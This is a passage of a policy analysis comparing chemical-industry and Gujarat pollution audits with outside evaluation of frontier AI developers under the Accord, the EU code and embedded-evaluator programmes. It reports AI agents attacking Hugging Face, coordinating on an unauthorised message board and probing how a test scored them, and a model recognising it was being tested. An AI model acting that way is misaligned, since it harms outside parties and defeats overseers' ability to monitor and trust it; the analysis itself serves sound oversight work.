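Members were dirtier than comparable firms and tended to be larger and better known. From 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors. In absolute terms, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after the programme began, but by only about 2 points among members.

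The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised large cuts that the programme had not caused. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

The study is better evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down. The gap in relative improvement between members and other firms was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms, a test that relies on the few companies that joined or left. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier.

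Another difficulty is that companies choose whether to join. If companies join because they find pollution hard to cut, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join, but it wouldn't directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. The method fails if improvements at one plant spread to the others.

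Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of that decline. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found increases of 7–9% in air pollution per employee, but only in some of its calculations. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

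The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% cut. The estimate fell to 0.66 when they instead matched members with similar non-members, so the true effect could be modest, but even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

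An unchecked pledge can still have value. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and injure its staff, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A company may well follow good advice about preventing explosions even if nobody checks, because it would suffer much of the harm from ignoring it.

### When auditors certify the management system

By 2002 the association was changing the programme. Terry Yosie, defending it in the Duke Chronicle, pointed to "a new mandatory security program with third-party verification". From 2005 the association also required outside certification of members' wider environmental and safety management, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007.

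*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes a certification process in which accredited firms audit a member's headquarters and some of its plants, and the member has to renew its certificate every three years. The auditors confirm that the company has a system for setting environmental goals, assessing its progress and meeting them, but they don't certify that its emissions are below any particular level.

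Two later studies found no clear benefit from certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

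Li and colleagues' result wasn't statistically significant, but accidents are rare, so they could have missed a moderate improvement. The programme also had less left to add by then, since US law covered 75% of its original activities by 2002, compared with 13% in 1988, according to the 2013 paper by Vidovic and colleagues. Even so, the two studies give serious reason to doubt that outside certification will make a weak code work. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The later data on emissions and accidents don't show that the programme has achieved it.

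The confidence calculation suggests one reason. Suppose every company that keeps its pledge has a proper management system, but so do 80% of those that break it, because a system is easy to set up and hard to use well. Even an auditor who can always tell whether a system exists will catch only 20% of the companies that break their pledges. After a clean report, confidence that a company is keeping its pledge is then 56%, barely higher than with no audit.

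ISO 14001, an international standard, also requires an environmental management system and an outside audit but sets no limits on emissions. Its results are more encouraging. Potoski and Prakash, whose theory of codes as clubs stresses outside audits, studied more than 3,000 American facilities that regulators classed as major sources of air pollution. In their 2005 paper, they found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after controlling for each facility's earlier emissions and legal compliance record. They concluded that outside audits could reduce slacking even if the public never saw the auditors' findings.

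Other studies of ISO 14001 disagree with one another, as the review by Vidovic and colleagues shows. Michael Toffel compared facilities by a different method in 2006 and also found larger emissions cuts at the certified ones. But King and two co-authors found in 2005 that certification was weakly associated with slower improvement. Michael Russo found in 2009 that emissions fell further the longer a facility stayed certified.

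ISO 14001 seems to do better than Responsible Care, even though the chemical industry's trade association modelled its certification on the ISO standard. Part of the reason may be that a facility usually seeks an ISO certificate because its managers or customers want one, whereas a chemical company had to get certified to stay in the association. Managers who volunteer for an audit may already plan to improve. Researchers try to correct for this, but they can't observe managers' plans.

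### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the auditors' incentives at only some plants. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The trial covered all 473 plants subject to compulsory private audits in two industrial regions. Most of the plants were textile factories.

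Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, barred audit firms from serving a plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors that filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that many auditors weren't taking all the measurements.

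For about half of the plants, they changed the system for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

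Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, where the auditors didn't expect a check. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the colleges found only 19% there. An auditor who invents a reading just under the limit doesn't have to measure anything and is less likely to attract the regulator's attention.

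The table covers all the pollutants. The last two rows are calculated from the study's figures, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as a breach.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
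| Share of breaches that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a reported "within the limit" was true | 66% | 92% |

The reform cut false clean readings by about 80%. The share of breaches that auditors reported, which corresponds to *d* in the example, rose from roughly 0.35 to 0.86. If a breach were worth 10 to a plant, the penalty needed to deter it would fall from about 29 to about 12.

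Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more breaches at the plants under the reformed system. The false readings therefore came mainly from how the audit market worked, and replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones would probably have done less good than changing who paid them.

Plants under the reformed system also cut pollution. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which had the strongest reason to cut pollution because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme breaches. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the gap also comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations.

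The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the trial can't show which of them caused the results. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could still bribe an auditor who earned higher fees, and if plants could dismiss their auditors, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. But the researchers didn't randomise their timing, so this evidence is weaker than the rest.

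### What verification costs

Honest audits cost more than dishonest ones. The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly double what plants had been paying, and someone also had to pay the colleges. Under a voluntary code, a company that finds the audit too expensive can refuse to sign.

Suppose a company gains 20 units if outsiders are certain it keeps its pledge, and 10 if they are 50% confident. If they start at 50%, a clean report from an honest auditor that catches 90% of companies that break their pledges raises the gain to about 18. A company that keeps its pledge would therefore pay up to about 8 for the audit. If everyone knows the auditor hides half of what it finds, a clean report adds only about 3. An audit that costs 5 is worth buying in the first case but not in the second. A convener that insists on expensive audits nobody trusts may drive away companies that keep their pledges.

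Audits are particularly hard on small companies because part of the cost is fixed. But there is little sign that outside certification drove many firms out of Responsible Care. King and Lenox counted 160 participating firms in 1996, and 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* gives a figure of more than 150 for 2023. The comparison is rough, because companies have merged and the two counts may not cover the same kinds of firm. Leaving the programme also means leaving the trade association, so members may accept an audit they would otherwise refuse. In Gujarat, about 70% of plants filed an audit under either system, but the law required them to.

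Outsiders may also infer too much from a narrow check. In the example where auditors confirm only that a management system exists, a clean report justifies 56% confidence, but a customer who thinks the auditor measured pollution might be 91% confident. This can happen even when the auditor's report is accurate, and the company can still print the certificate on its brochures.

A company may even want a narrow check for legal protection. King and Lenox describe how membership can work as a kind of insurance. After an accident, a company can argue that it followed accepted practice and wasn't negligent. Defenders of the White House Accord welcome this use of audit records. They may be right if the audits are thorough, but superficial audits could help a reckless developer look careful.

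Finally, companies can behave better while they are being tested. Plants in Gujarat knew in advance when their auditor was coming, and could run their pollution controls that day and switch them off afterwards. Some of the gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges' may therefore reflect lower emissions that day rather than false reports. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. Unannounced checks make this harder, but they require access at short notice, which companies dislike.

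### What carries over to AI

The Accord has almost the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's ordinary system, because each signatory chooses its own auditor, as plants did in Gujarat. Gujarat already had qualification and rotation rules for auditors and could strike them off, but they still reported only about a third of breaches. Similar rules for AI auditors are unlikely to be enough on their own. If there are enough competent auditors, a convener could collect fees from all signatories, assign the auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat some of the work.

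Under the Accord, auditors are to assess whether an AI company's internal controls work. An auditor could take this to mean confirming that the company has procedures and follows them, or testing whether the controls catch a model that misbehaves. The chemical industry's results under Responsible Care suggest that the first kind of audit might change very little.

Exposure must also have serious consequences. In the year before the Gujarat trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the study, so owners had good reason to fear an honest report. King and Lenox make a similar point about the American nuclear industry, whose self-regulation one detailed study judged highly successful. The industry's own institute inspected plants and twice passed its assessment to the federal regulator, which shut down a reactor in one of those cases. The EU's AI Office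 could fill the regulator's role for the EU code. The Accord gives no regulator such a role, though the Federal Trade Commission could act against false statements.

Like AI, the nuclear industry has few companies, but they had less reason to cut corners. Regulation limited competition between electricity producers, while frontier developers can lose customers to a rival within months. This competition raises *b*, the benefit of breaking a pledge, so AI probably needs stricter checks or heavier penalties than nuclear power did.

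The accident studies suggest that AI developers will keep some promises without much checking. A developer has its own reasons to guard its model's weights, because their theft would hurt it directly. It has weaker reasons to prevent harm that would fall mostly on strangers, so outside checks are likely to be most valuable for promises to prevent that kind of harm.

The biggest difference between auditing pollution in Gujarat and auditing AI developers is measurement. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods. The legal limit for boiler soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. If an auditor reported 140 and the college found 300 ten days later, the auditor would have to explain the discrepancy. AI has no agreed unit for how well a company monitors its models' alignment. Two competent teams can also get different results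 from the same model, depending on the instructions and tools they give it.

Without an agreed measurement, repeating an auditor's work reveals much less about the auditor's honesty. Suppose a convener re-checks 20 of an auditor's findings and disagrees with seven. If honest teams normally disagree 5% of the time, the convener should expect one disagreement, and seven would be almost conclusive evidence of a problem. If honest teams disagree 25% of the time, the convener should expect five, and an honest auditor would produce seven or more about one time in five. A rate of 25% is plausible, since the scorers of the 2023 White House commitments disagreed about that often.

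Paying auditors for accuracy has the same problem. In Gujarat, the bonus depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. If an AI auditor's bonus depended on agreeing with a second team, both might learn to give the conventional answer, and an auditor that found something new and alarming could lose money for reporting it.

Researchers also have fewer cases to learn from in AI. The Gujarat trial compared hundreds of plants and the chemical studies compared thousands, but only six companies signed the Accord. King and Lenox could measure results independently of the code by using the federal register of toxic releases, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Plants pollute every day, but the worst harms that AI codes address may never have happened, so researchers could learn little from even a perfect register of disasters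 about which developers are careful.

Changes in behaviour during testing may also be a worse problem for AI models than for chemical plants. A plant runs differently on inspection day only if its managers decide that it should, whereas an AI model may behave differently in a test without anyone intending it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes recognised that it was being tested. An evaluator could then accurately measure how the model behaves in tests and still be wrong about how it behaves in use.

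AI is easier to check than a factory in one respect. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model so that a second team can run the same test on it months later, whereas the waste water an auditor sampled in March is gone by April. Conveners could use repeat tests to find out how often competent teams agree before they punish an auditor whose results differ from those of others.

Some facts about AI developers need no such research, because any competent checker would record them the same way. These include whether a company ran a test it had listed, how many days outside testers had with a model, and whether a report to the board matches the company's internal log of incidents. An auditor could verify these now, and a second auditor could detect a false report by the first. But they are mostly facts about procedure, like the management systems in the chemical industry, so a clean report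 on them shouldn't make anyone very confident that a model is safe.

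## Who checks frontier developers, and what they can see

An outsider can check a frontier developer by reading what it publishes, auditing its controls, testing its models or, at the deepest level, working inside the company as an embedded evaluator with continuing access to its models and staff. Deeper checks show more, but the developer must permit them and usually limits what the evaluator may publish.

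| Depth | Who does it | Who pays | What they see | Who may publish | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading published documents | Academics, non-profits, journalists | Donors, universities, news outlets | What the company chose to publish | Anyone | Whatever the company left out, and whether the rest is true |
| Auditing controls | Assurance firms and specialist evaluators | Usually the developer | Policies, records and staff within an agreed scope | Depends on the contract; the Accord requires only a report to the company's board | Risks outside the scope, and often how the model itself behaves |
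| Testing the model | Government institutes, non-profits, contractors | Governments, donors or the developer | Usually a nearly finished model | Often needs the developer's consent, unless anyone can download the model | Earlier versions, use inside the company, and the company's procedures |
| Embedded evaluation | A few research organisations | Donors, in METR's case; terms vary | Internal models, data, monitoring records and some staff | Usually the evaluator, after the developer's redactions | Whatever the developer puts off limits; for the public, also the redacted evidence |

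Developers choose most of the people who test their models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission. None of the 15 covers a model from Google or Meta. METR takes no payment for this work, but the companies give it free access and computing credits.

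Governments also test models before release, at public expense. RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements* reports that in May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Even a skilled tester who sees only the finished model can miss a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, as the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face did. Much of the risk depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, which studies deception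 by AI models, has an interest in the argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but the Hugging Face attack supports the argument.

### External evaluation under the EU code

The EU code has more detailed rules on outside testing than the other main codes. Signatories to its safety and security chapter must have independent external evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk, as well as testing it themselves. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, and good enough security to protect what they learn. The company must give them adequate access, information and time.

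A company can skip the external evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through a full assessment. It can also skip it if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one, for example after keeping a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

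Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. Without them, a developer that updates a model every few weeks would have to repeat nearly identical tests, and a company might have to hire an unqualified evaluator just to comply. But the company itself judges whether a new model is similar enough to an old one to qualify, and its search for an evaluator could easily fail because so few are qualified.

A company that uses an exception has to justify it in its report to the AI Office, which can ask for more information. The Commission's information requests in August 2026 already covered independent evaluation, among other subjects. The public is less likely to learn that a company used an exception, because companies have to publish only summaries of these reports, and only in some cases.

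The code also requires signatories to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for responsible testing and publication. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

### The Accord's auditors and deadlines

A White House statement of 3 December 2026 set dates for the Accord's first steps. According to CNA, each signatory has until 31 December to set up an internal safety team, hire the outside auditor the Accord requires, and announce how it will introduce its controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have a board committee review compliance by then.

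Under this timetable, a company may hire its auditor a month before it finishes the standards that the auditor will apply. Each company can also write its own internal standards, so one with weak standards could get as favourable a report as one with strict standards. A reader who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell which company had the stricter standards.

The statement gives precise dates but, in CNA's account, no penalty for missing them. Press accounts differ on how firm the dates are. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes "official deadlines" for the goals of a "nonbinding accord", and both descriptions fit the statement.

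The Accord also leaves open who may serve as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes two risks. A firm could audit controls it helped the developer design, or it could accept a narrow scope, find nothing wrong, and leave customers thinking it had approved the whole system. Desai's company, Schellman, sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter qualification rules, but both problems are known from other kinds of auditing.

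The Accord also allows an "evaluator", so a signatory might not hire a traditional audit firm. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has said its embedded assessments support its commitments under the Accord. It is unclear whether OpenAI will count one of the organisations doing these assessments as the external auditor due by 31 December.

### What METR found at OpenAI

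METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders can learn in a short time inside a developer. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. They wanted to judge the agents' behaviour for themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's view.

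The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI's test scored them rather than to steal the answers.

Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems, but it couldn't read the agents' messages to each other. An evaluator testing a single finished model couldn't have discovered the message board either. The evidence was in OpenAI's records, so outsiders needed access to those records or OpenAI's account of them.

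METR called its investigation brief, and OpenAI could redact the report. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. A statement like this is useful in any audit report because readers otherwise can't tell whether missing details were important.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises what METR thinks investigators should cover after such an incident. They should establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should also check whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower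 first one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It reasoned that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of that material would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators could see the material and publish their conclusions.

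*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes an arrangement in which six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

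METR had to negotiate for these terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic then became more open in the talks, according to one of Reuters' sources. A less prominent evaluator might not have gotten the same terms.

Anthropic plans three levels of access, and only METR has the highest:

- At the first level, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
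- At the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly.
- At the third, they get employee-like access, with similar publication rights to those at the second.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also due to test models. Evaluators at the first level can help Anthropic find mistakes, but the public can't infer much from their silence, because Anthropic may have refused them permission to publish.

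METR had already done another in-depth assessment at Anthropic, separate from the September promise. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself probably accounted for much of the increase.

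METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one and other internal data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

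No one could have established this from the public report alone. That is good evidence that deep access adds something to voluntary disclosure, even at a company that discloses more than most. Anthropic also let METR publish a conclusion that contradicted the company's own, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't use redactions simply to hide bad news.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence of the redactions by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said details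 of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

McCandlish's second reason is serious, because publishing the details could increase the risk METR was assessing. But readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of checking its evidence. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team could have drawn different conclusions from the same data.

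### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Organisation | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; the quality of its monitoring | Two assessments planned; METR sets priorities within the chosen run |
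| Transluce | The tests OpenAI uses to judge its models' alignment after training | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, testing and internal use, which a test of a finished model would miss. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own evaluations, which could reveal whether they are good at catching deception. If they aren't, a good result in an OpenAI system card is weaker evidence than it seems.

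Apollo's access has limits that employees don't face. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that it covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold information merely for being unfavourable. Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but OpenAI must authorise them.

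Apollo also can't freely publish what OpenAI employees tell it. Its terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), require either formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The requirement protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's tip may be the only sign of a problem that nobody has written down.

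Critics say this isn't what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that in September he spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

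Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks well of the four organisations and is glad the work is happening, but he agrees that it falls short of the promise. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. The terms support his view that the programme falls short, at least in this first phase, because they limit the organisations to a list of approved colleagues, a restriction employees don't have.

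Limits on what evaluators can see can matter more than their skill. In the earlier example, half of all companies keep their pledge, and a clean report justifies confidence of 1/(2 − *d*) that a company is one of them, where *d* is the share of pledge-breakers that the check exposes. Suppose evaluators can see records that would reveal 40% of pledge-breakers, and they catch 90% of those. Then *d* is 0.36, and confidence after a clean report is only 61%. Perfect evaluators with the same access would raise it to 63%. With the original evaluators' skill but access to records that would reveal 90% of pledge-breakers, *d* would be 0.81 and confidence would be 84%.

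### Audit legislation in California and Illinois

State legislators want to make some of these checks compulsory or more reliable. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, which developers could no longer refuse as they can under every voluntary code. California considered a similar requirement for SB 53 but dropped it before the bill passed. Until 2028, the Accord's weaker requirement will probably matter more to American developers.

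Under California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers that obtained it would have gained some protection against lawsuits over harm their models caused. This protection could attract companies that would refuse an audit if offered nothing in return. It could also attract reckless companies, so a lenient certifier might do more harm than having none.

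Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors, in the same year. Its original text would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct to that agency. At present, customers have no official place to check an AI auditor's record.

A register of auditors or an annual audit requirement would help, but neither would stop a developer from picking a lenient auditor. Gujarat had similar rules for industrial pollution, and its auditors still left most breaches unreported.

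### Objections and proposed remedies

There may not be enough qualified people to check even the six signatories of the Accord. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about both companies. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners and wants the number of evaluators to grow as models become more capable.

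Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but they may not need to. Suppose a company has thousands of incident reports and has mishandled 5% of them. A random sample of 60 would include at least one mishandled report about 95% of the time. If the company had mishandled only one report in 2,000, the same sample would include one only about 3% of the time. A small team can therefore find common failures but will usually miss rare ones, and for AI a single failure could be very serious. The calculation also fails if the company chooses the sample, so evaluators should pick the records and the employees themselves.

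Desai suggests combining technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, with auditors, who know how to examine controls and evidence. She cites a joint offering from AICPA (the American accountants' institute) and AIUC (an AI certification company) that pairs a standard audit of controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Such schemes could increase the supply of auditors faster than training more people like METR's staff. But the tests would need to be demanding, since certification of management systems did little to reduce the chemical industry's emissions.

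Developers also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, and OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI shows why such rules are needed. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. The public shouldn't treat Goodfire's research for OpenAI as an audit, even if the research is excellent.

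Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced how it ran an earlier assessment of several developers. It let participants leave without public notice and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. Letting companies leave quietly probably made it easier for them to join, but a developer with alarming results could have left unnoticed, and readers of the final report couldn't have drawn any conclusion from its absence.

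A convener could address this by assigning evaluators and paying them from a shared fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Because only a few organisations can do the evaluations, the assignment couldn't be very random, and some would have to assess several competing developers. Even so, a developer couldn't replace an evaluator for reporting bad news. Neither the Accord nor the two companies' programmes work this way.

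Confidentiality is a harder problem, because an evaluator with deep access attracts thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March, and in May tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a part of its systems it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. It also restricts what its own staff know. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

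These incidents justify some of the developers' caution about access, but not every redaction. A company could give a regulator the complete report and publish the redacted one. The regulator could check whether the redactions were fair without helping competitors. Evaluators should also state publicly what kind of evidence the company removed and how much their conclusions depended on it, as METR did at Anthropic.

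No common standard yet covers what evaluators should see, test or publish. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent review of auditors' work, with requirements that small developers can afford. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and about limits on access. A developer could adopt METR's proposals now, because none requires researchers to agree first on how to measure alignment.

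A joint standards body could turn such proposals into rules for every developer, but neither company's programme is one. OpenAI has said only that it expects to share what it learns and help establish industry best practices. If developers set up a joint body, they will have to decide whether evaluators and governments get a vote. If the assessed companies write the standard alone, it could make OpenAI's list of approved employees the industry norm.
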